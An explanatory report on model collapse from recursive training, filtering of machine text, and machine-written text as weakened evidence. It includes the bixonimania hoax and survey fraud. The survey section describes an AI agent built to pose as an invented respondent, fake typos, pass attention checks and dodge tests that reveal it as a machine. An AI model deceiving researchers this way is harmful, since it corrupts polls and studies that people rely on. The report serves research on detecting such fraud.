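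Later generations of the model wrote more text to which the original model assigned a very high probability. They also wrote some passages that the original would almost never have produced, so not all of the errors made the text blander.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss of variety worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random, so it leaves out unlikely wording in every generation. The model was very small by current standards. To save computation, the researchers fine-tuned it instead of training it from scratch. The biggest difference from normal practice is that, in the main condition, each generation's data replaced all earlier data.

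### Whether new data replaces old

Developers usually reuse their earlier datasets and add new web text. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) found this pattern in what the developers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models have disclosed, though disclosures since 2023 contain much less detail.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping the original data changes the outcome of training on machine-written text. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote as much text as the original dataset contained. The researchers either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both.

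The models' error on test stories rose with each generation under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a third condition with equally large datasets made up entirely of new synthetic text. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that both keeping the original data and having more data matter. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with human writing, which is much more varied.

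The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation adds random noise to its synthetic data. If data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the total, so its noise shifts the fitted weights by 1/i as much, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the approximate error as a multiple of the first model's:

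| Generations | New data replace old | New data replace old, but each dataset is larger | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, yet the error is still less than two thirds higher than the first model's. However, no later model is better than the first.

Accumulation works better in some settings than in others. In an experiment with a model that generates images of faces, the error still rose with accumulated data, though much more slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

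### The effect of a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a less reassuring conclusion: even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, a model can stop improving as its dataset grows. They too studied linear regression, but with synthetic data that follow a slightly wrong rule. If the dataset has n examples with d inputs each, a share p of them is synthetic, σ² is the noise in the data and c² measures how wrong the synthetic rule is:

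error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.01 if all of them are real and 0.02 if 10% are synthetic. With a million examples, the error is 0.0001 for real data and 0.0101 for the mixture, about a hundred times as high.

At a synthetic share of 1%, the error floor is 0.0001. This increases the error by 1% with 10,000 examples and doubles it with a million. So a small synthetic share limits how much a model can gain from more data, but it may do no noticeable harm with smaller datasets. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but only a weight of zero removes it.

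This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because the two teams define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error keeps growing over the generations. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the synthetic data's quality fixed and ask whether the error keeps falling as the dataset grows, so they count an error that levels off as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not.

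Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of simple stories and a similar model's imitations of them. With even a moderate share of imitations, the models improved more slowly as the training data grew. The researchers expected the models to stop improving eventually, as Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) had argued in *A Tale of Tails*, but slower improvement alone doesn't establish that.

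### When later models can still improve

If the models that write the synthetic text get better, its errors may shrink too. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied this case. Their simplified language model estimates the probability of each next token by counting how often it occurs in a given context. Each generation trains on a new mixture of fresh human text and text from the previous model, without knowing which is which. With a synthetic share p and a large dataset, their result is approximately:

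new error ≈ sampling error + p² × previous error

This has the same form as Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, except that the previous model's error takes the place of c². If every generation's dataset is the same size, the error settles at 1/(1 − p²) times the first model's:

- With 24% synthetic text, it ends up about 6% higher.
- With 50%, it ends up 33% higher.
- With 90%, it ends up more than five times as high.

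The 24% matches Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages, but their estimate includes every page with some AI-generated or AI-edited text, so AI's share of the total text is probably lower.

If the datasets keep growing and the human share stays above some fixed level, the error falls to zero. It also falls to zero if the human share declines toward zero, as long as the decline is slow enough and the datasets grow fast enough. Accumulating old data without adding any fresh human text can't bring the error to zero.

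This result's main weakness is its assumption that the model can represent human writing exactly and is always trained to. Chatbot developers train their models to write differently from most people. More data wouldn't remove that difference, so a fixed c² probably describes it better. These theories also leave out people's choices about which outputs to publish. Someone who discards nine poor drafts and posts the tenth changes the distribution of machine text on the web, possibly for the better.

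In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) ask whether a model can learn at all when its own output is fed back to it. They treat this as a game between the model, called the generator, and an opponent. The opponent secretly chooses a language, defined as a set of valid strings, and reveals examples one at a time. The generator must eventually produce only new, valid strings. With "replay", the opponent may also show the generator its own earlier outputs, including its mistakes, without labelling them as such.

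Replay makes no difference if some fixed number of examples is enough for every language the opponent could choose. If the number needed can depend on the language, replay can make a winnable game unwinnable. If the generator only has to succeed eventually, it still can with replay whenever the possible languages can be listed, even if the list is infinite.

A generator that ignores every example matching an earlier output can lose information it needs, because some of those outputs may have been valid. One of Racca and colleagues' methods therefore restricts what the generator produces at the start. These are worst-case results about whether success is possible, so they don't predict how much worse a real model would get. Ignoring earlier outputs would also be harder for a developer, which may have records of its own models' output but not of its competitors'.

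### Synthetic data made on purpose

Developers also choose to train on large amounts of machine-written text. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, NVIDIA had language models rephrase about 2 trillion tokens of web text for its Nemotron-CC dataset, and the Chinese developer Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models. Hugging Face trained its own SmolLM3 first on web text, then almost entirely on the output of other companies' models.

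Training on text generated for that purpose is different from training on whatever a crawler finds. A model that rephrases an encyclopedia article starts with facts that people wrote down. A model that writes solutions to maths problems may get many wrong, but a program can check the answers and keep only the correct solutions. The check adds information that the model's output alone doesn't contain. Most of the experiments on collapse had no such check and trained each model on everything the previous one wrote.

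*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data is public. The researchers first trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mainly from crawled sources, and then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as maths and coding. They deliberately included records of step-by-step reasoning in the second stage, and used synthetic examples with long reasoning in later training.

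The largest reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6% on a 2024 maths competition, compared with 4.6% for Olmo 2 Instruct, an earlier model of the same size. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored lower, at 30.9% compared with 37.2%. Many other things changed between the two models, so neither difference shows the effect of synthetic data alone. But the maths result suggests that training on machine-written text doesn't always make a model worse.

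Rephrasing has its own risks, because it can improve a page's prose while leaving false claims in place, as Graf and colleagues found.

### Evidence from real crawls

Researchers could directly measure how machine-written web text affects models by training identical models on crawls from different years, or on one recent crawl with and without its machine-written pages.

Comparisons between crawls from different years are hard to interpret because the crawls differ in more than how much machine-written text they contain. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes removing duplicates across 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest, so that an old crawl kept only text that had not appeared in a later one. About 31 billion tokens of one 2013 crawl survived. A model trained on them did worse than a model trained on the text that had been removed, because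 the surviving text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Someone who compared this crawl with a recent one might have attributed a difference caused by deduplication to machine-written text.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test with and without machine text. Its program scores a whole collection instead of single pages. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare phrases appear and how much predictability scores from three small language models differ, then compares the results with those for older human text.

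In a small fine-tuning experiment, adding machine text did not measurably reduce the model's accuracy, so the experiment couldn't show whether removing that text helps. It did show a risk in removing more text than was machine-written. The experiment didn't use text from models trained on other models' output, so it provides little evidence about effects that build up over generations of models.

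A much larger set of experiments suggests that big models can tolerate a lot of poor text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Adding documents of random letters did little harm to large models, and they also learned something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

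The result may not matter for real training runs for some time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving a crawl of 240 trillion tokens unfiltered could become the best choice once training uses about 10^30 operations. A million chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 30 years to perform that many.

The study also isn't a test of machine-written text, because all the crawled pages date from before 2023. A large model can probably learn to treat random letters as a separate kind of document, so they don't affect its ordinary prose. Fluent pages with subtle errors would be harder to separate. Mohri and colleagues note that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, although they didn't find much of it in Common Crawl.

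No frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is known to have become worse because of machine-written text on the web. The best models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, while the share of pages with AI text rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. This is good evidence against a rapid collapse, but much weaker evidence against a small loss, because developers also used more computing power, better methods and purpose-made data, which could have hidden one. The leading companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't repeat the training with the machine text removed. Tests that mainly cover well-known subjects could also miss a loss of rare knowledge.

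### Filtering out machine text

Zhang and colleagues found that FineWeb's filters remove most of the nonsense produced by crawler traps. Well-written machine text is harder to filter out because a chatbot's article has complete sentences, correct punctuation and little repetition, which are the features such filters select for.

A developer could use a detector instead. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for the result. If a share h of the text is human, and the detector has a false-positive rate f and a false-negative rate m:

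human share after filtering = h(1 − f) / (h(1 − f) + (1 − h)m)

Suppose that 24% of a corpus is machine-written, and that a detector wrongly flags 1% of human text and misses 28% of machine text. Removing the text it flags would reduce the machine-written share to about 8%. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's model, that would lower the long-run increase in error from about 6% to less than 1%. So a detector could help to clean a corpus even if it misses more than a quarter of the machine text.

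The formula treats all human text as interchangeable, which it isn't. For example, a developer who applied the open Pangram model to every page might discard more than a quarter of the human writing on bilingual pages like those Visokay and colleagues tested. If those pages contained knowledge found on few other pages, the filter would cause the loss of rare content it was supposed to prevent.

As machine text gets closer to human text, it becomes harder to filter out, but in these theories it also does less damage, because the differences from human text are what mislead the next model. The most troublesome text would pass the detector but still be wrong in ways the detector doesn't measure.

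Watermarks are a partial solution, because a developer can search a crawl for its own watermark but needs the key or access to the detector to find another company's.

### Inherited style

Machine text could make models more alike without making them less capable. Vu and colleagues studied what happens when several companies each start with some private data and some shared public data, then all train on the combined text their models publish. They found, in both theory and experiments with language models, that a model can learn from another company's private data through the text that company's model publishes, but that the models also become more similar on tasks they share. The theory leaves out new human text, which might preserve some of the differences.

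Mixing text from several models may not do much to protect variety. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) experimented with GPT-2 and found that larger shares of synthetic text did more damage. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.68 to 0.38. When all the training text was synthetic, using several models instead of one to produce it lowered perplexity by about 2 points, which was barely statistically significant. When half the text was real, using several models made no difference.

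Visokay and colleagues say that earlier language models increasingly shape the style of newer ones, but they didn't test this. The effect was probably limited in the base models that Xu and colleagues studied, since GPTZero and Pangram classified most of the models' text as human. If these models had picked up much chatbot style from the web, the detectors should have flagged more of their text. The effect could be larger in base models trained on later web crawls.

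A model might also pick up another model's stock phrases or its name. People post chatbot conversations online, including some in which the chatbot identifies itself, but few pages mention a new model before its release. A new model could therefore give an older model's name when a user asks what it is, unless its developer trains it to answer correctly. Such an answer wouldn't show that the model learned the name from the web, because the developer might have deliberately trained it on the older model's output.

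## Machine-written text as evidence

A detailed account of a flooded road used to be some evidence of a flood, because the writer had usually been there or had at least put effort into the account. Language models can now produce such accounts with almost no human effort, so text is weaker evidence than it was, even when nobody has shown that a particular text is false.

### The argument from cost

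The argument has four steps:

1. A detailed, coherent report used to take effort, and usually some observation or thought.
2. People who had seen something were therefore much more likely to write one than people who hadn't.
3. A model can write an equally detailed report in seconds for someone who has seen nothing.
4. So the existence of a report is now weaker evidence that anybody saw what it describes.

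For two decades, survey researchers treated careful, coherent answers as good data, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. But an AI agent can answer questions about a shampoo fluently and at length without ever having used it, as Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*.

The second step matters most, because a text's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the text is to appear if its claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a council gets a detailed letter about a lane that floods. If the lane really floods, there is a 40% chance that someone sends such a letter, and if it doesn't, a 2% chance. The letter then multiplies the odds of flooding by 20, so a council that had put the chance of flooding at 20% should raise it to 83%. Now suppose language models raise the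 two chances of getting a letter to 60% and 15%. The letter then multiplies the odds by only 4, and the same council should raise its estimate to only 50%.

If models had doubled both chances, the ratio would still be 20 and the letter would be as strong evidence as before. The argument therefore holds only if models make fabrication easier by more than they make honest reporting easier. That is plausible, since a model helps an honest witness only with the wording but also gives a fabricator the details. Models also have a benefit, because some witnesses who write badly will now send a letter.

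The first step was never entirely true. Retraction Watch (2025) describes a case report in the journal *Medicine* about a man whose heart was in his abdomen. The journal retracted it after critics said they believed its images came from a satirical 2015 paper. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found a global industry of people who fill out survey questionnaires for money. Many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English. Where fabrication was this common, text was already weak evidence, so models could weaken it less. But each of those people still had to spend time on every questionnaire, so models probably matter most where a fabricator needs a large amount of text.

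The argument also doesn't apply to text whose value never depended on effort. One entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated. The summary correctly reports that researchers in Gothenburg invented an eye disease and that chatbots repeated it. It informs a reader as well as a human-written summary would, but it isn't additional independent evidence of the events.

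### Ten pages from one page

If ten pages all derive from one page, they are one witness. Most real cases are less clear-cut, because sources share some of their errors and not others. Suppose that several websites estimate the size of a march, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n such estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

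effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten sites with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent sites. At that correlation, even a million sites would provide no more evidence than two independent ones.

A model can reword one page ten times, and the results look like separate accounts. Newspapers have long reprinted agency reports, but a reprint uses the same words, so a reader or a program can recognise it. Pages written by the same model may also share errors, even without a common source page. Tchernichovski and Jacoby say that AI agents deployed at scale are often nearly identical clones.

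Yu and colleagues tested what happens to a search system when reworded pages accumulate. For each of 1,000 questions with known answers, they collected ten pages from Google. A small model wrote 20 more pages per question, each merging a random selection of the original ten into an article designed to rank well. The researchers added these one at a time, until 20 of the 30 pages were machine-written. They ranked the pages with either BM25, the keyword method, or a language model, and had a model answer each question from the top results.

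| Machine share of all pages | Machine share of top ten: BM25 | Machine share of top ten: model ranking | Correct answers: BM25 | Correct answers: model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

Someone who monitored only accuracy would have noticed nothing. Accuracy held up because 67% of the machine-written pages contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the originals. The machine-written pages presumably did better because each one drew on several originals, but they couldn't add any new evidence. If one original gave the wrong year for a battle, several pages built from it might repeat that year and appear to confirm one another.

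Yu and colleagues call the resulting system brittle, a reasonable inference, but this part of the experiment didn't plant an error and trace what happened to it. The instructions also told the model to use distinctive keywords from the originals, so the design built in some of the ranking advantage. Nobody checked that people had written the Google pages.

### Machine-written pages among cited sources

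AI search systems already cite a fair number of machine-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different sources, and Pangram classified about 16% of the 19,154 with extractable text as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

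The true figure may be higher. The researchers also ran Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same share of machine-written pages among the cited sources and flagged no human-written ones, about 23% of the readable sources would be machine-written. This estimate assumes that a model wrote every article on the seven sites, which nobody confirmed.

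According to the paper's text, the environment had the highest share of AI-written sources, but by the paper's own counts Pangram flagged 16.3% of all sources cited on health and 13.3% of those on the environment.

The audit shows how hard it is for a reader to tell how many independent sources support an answer. The researchers searched 200 flagged pages for any disclosure of AI involvement and found none. One frequently cited site, factually.co, describes itself on its homepage as an "AI-powered research tool", so when a chatbot cites it, a user may be reading one model's summary of another's. The audit didn't test whether the flagged pages were accurate or whether they had influenced the answers.

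### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether language models would absorb it. The disease supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed.

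The team left plenty of clues that the work was fake. *Bixonimania* (2024), one of the preprints, reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The abstract contains no such open admission, but a specialist would have noticed its errors. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and refers to skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. The reference list, however, includes three supposed earlier studies of bixonimania, so a quick reader would think other teams had already described it.

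In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the made-up disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots suggested bixonimania after conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions.

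*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients in India with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence of its discussion describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites research on it. The article appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, so the three dermatologists, the reviewers and the editors all failed to stop the reference. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly rely on AI tools for references they haven't read, but nobody has shown that this happened here. She believes the citation made chatbots' answers about bixonimania more confident.

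According to Futurism, the journal retracted the article only after *Nature* asked about it, on the grounds that three references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. The preprint server withdrew the trial report by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it. After the hoax was exposed, a viral thread falsely claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, according to the newsletter aicentral. The number was OpenAI's estimate of daily health questions on all topics.

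By late 2024, blog posts, preprints, a journal article and several chatbots all treated the disease as real, and in every case the claim came from a single team. The case would be the same whether or not a model helped to write the preprints, because a handful of texts was enough and people could have written them by hand in any earlier decade.

It is unclear from this case whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or found it through search. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl and training data, but she also mentions that chatbots take live information from the internet. The earliest answers more likely came from search. The chatbots were describing bixonimania in April 2024, within weeks of the first blog post and before the trial report appeared on 6 May, and developers normally need much longer than that to collect text, train a model and release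 it. Later answers could have come from either route. In March 2026 ChatGPT called the disease probably made up and then, a few days later, real, which could reflect different search results or just the randomness of sampling. As with the Pravda claims, a test with search switched off would have helped to show whether the answers came from training or search.

### Surveys answered by models

A survey is useful only if the people answering it have the opinions or experience it asks about. Westwood built a program that answers online surveys as an invented person, and reported the results in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). The program uses OpenAI's o4-mini, keeps to an assigned age, income, education and party, remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible spelling mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are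 questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Researchers also tried to expose it as a machine by setting tasks that few people can do, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN, but it declined 97.7% of them.

Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential race, with about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. So few were needed because the race was close, and a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is 16 people.

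This shows what a program can do, but not how many programs are doing it, as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey when somebody gives it the link, and an agent that keeps up an account on a survey platform without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is harder, because the better platforms track identities, devices and behaviour over time. The distinction is sound, although *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected the reply and two of its five authors have ties to the survey platform Prolific.

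An open link has none of those protections. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a September 2025 survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks, and the total rose to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common AI-agent responses are on seven platforms. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that best separated the two groups. Every agent working from a simple prompt failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4% of the people. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped accepting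 new customers.

If the tests caught every agent, correcting for false positives would lower Prolific's figure to about 4%. But people at home may paste text or look things up more often than people sitting with a research assistant, so some of the remaining failures are probably human.

Two other studies found the same gap between Mechanical Turk and the other platforms, but at very different levels. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that used Prolific's own detection tool. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025 and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs.

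| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Any open answer apparently written with a model's help | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Retraction Watch, on Prolific's study | Responses that probably didn't come from a person | About 16% | Under 1% (12 other firms) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing at least one of five tests | 41% | 6% to 20% (six platforms) |

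Much of the spread comes from what each team counted. Xu and Malkin included people who used a model only to polish their answers, and could not confirm their suspicions. Prolific's tool correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine the tool and that the company has a stake in the result. Prolific's researchers also found that real chatbots answered the survey much better than the responses the tool had flagged, so many of the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

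Suspicious behaviour isn't proof of bots either. One team thought odd response times revealed bots in its own Prolific data, but accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the pattern didn't establish this. The team still considers online behavioural studies vulnerable.

AI-written responses can change a study's result. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

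Prose quality helped little in distinguishing agents from people. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that ordinary detectors easily recognise simple AI answers but perform close to chance when an agent imitates a whole respondent. Zhang and colleagues' best single test measured typing, and no in-person participant failed it, while every agent given a simple prompt did.

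A specialist who knew the tests in advance built an agent that avoided detection. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby conclude that economics is the main protection for now, which they find "not very reassuring" because the cost of running agents keeps falling. A sevenfold drop would make this agent profitable, but someone who wants to influence a poll doesn't need a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 fake respondents would cost $324, although the attacker would also need 52 accounts that the pollster selected.

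### Crowd work and peer review

Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, often for researchers who want a person to do them. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a model when asked to summarise a text. Self-reported use is lower. In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, two thirds said they had never used a model for open-ended questions, and fewer than 10% said they used one very frequently. People may under-report their use even when promised that admitting it won't count against them.

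Asking participants not to use AI can help. Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 people on Prolific and suspected none of them of using it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also produced worse data, so answers people write themselves aren't necessarily careful.

Conferences ask for several reviews of each paper because different readers notice different problems. A detector classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. If those reviews were spread at random and each paper had three reviews, about half of the papers would have at least one AI-generated review and 11% would have two or more. Two reviews from the same model may miss the same problems, and an editor could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The 21% figure describes only the wording of the reviews. A reviewer might have read the paper closely and had a model write up the notes,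 in which case the review still reports a person's judgement.

### What keeps its value

People wrote nearly all text from before late 2022, so researchers test detectors on it, and its wording still shows that someone put effort into writing it. The date printed on a page is much weaker evidence of its age than an archive's record of when it copied the page, because anyone can backdate a page.

Dated archives can also expose an invented history. If the supposed 2023 studies of bixonimania were real, the word should appear somewhere in copies from that year. But old text can be false, as the satirical heart paper shows, and a collection that ends in 2022 contains nothing about later events.

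Claims that readers can check outside the text lose the least value as evidence when a machine may have written them. If a driver can go and look at a bridge, it doesn't matter who wrote that it was closed. Anyone who tried to contact the bixonimania authors' university would have found that it didn't exist, and a dermatologist could have seen from the abstract that something was wrong. But the check has to go beyond other text, because looking up the disease in a second chatbot or in *Cureus* would have seemed to confirm it.

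Opinions and private experiences are harder to verify, because often the only evidence is what a person reports. Knowing who is speaking helps. A named witness can answer questions and has a reputation to lose, and a survey platform that knows its members can notice when one starts behaving like a program. Records of how a text was written can help show that a particular person wrote it. None of this guarantees that an author was careful, since the three dermatologists signed their article with their real names and hospital.

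Stronger identity checks could also discourage some people from taking part in surveys. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect a move towards video monitoring, eye tracking and other biometric tests, which are harder to fake than typing. They warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry would be the most likely to refuse. Survey results could then misrepresent the population even if every respondent was confirmed to be human.
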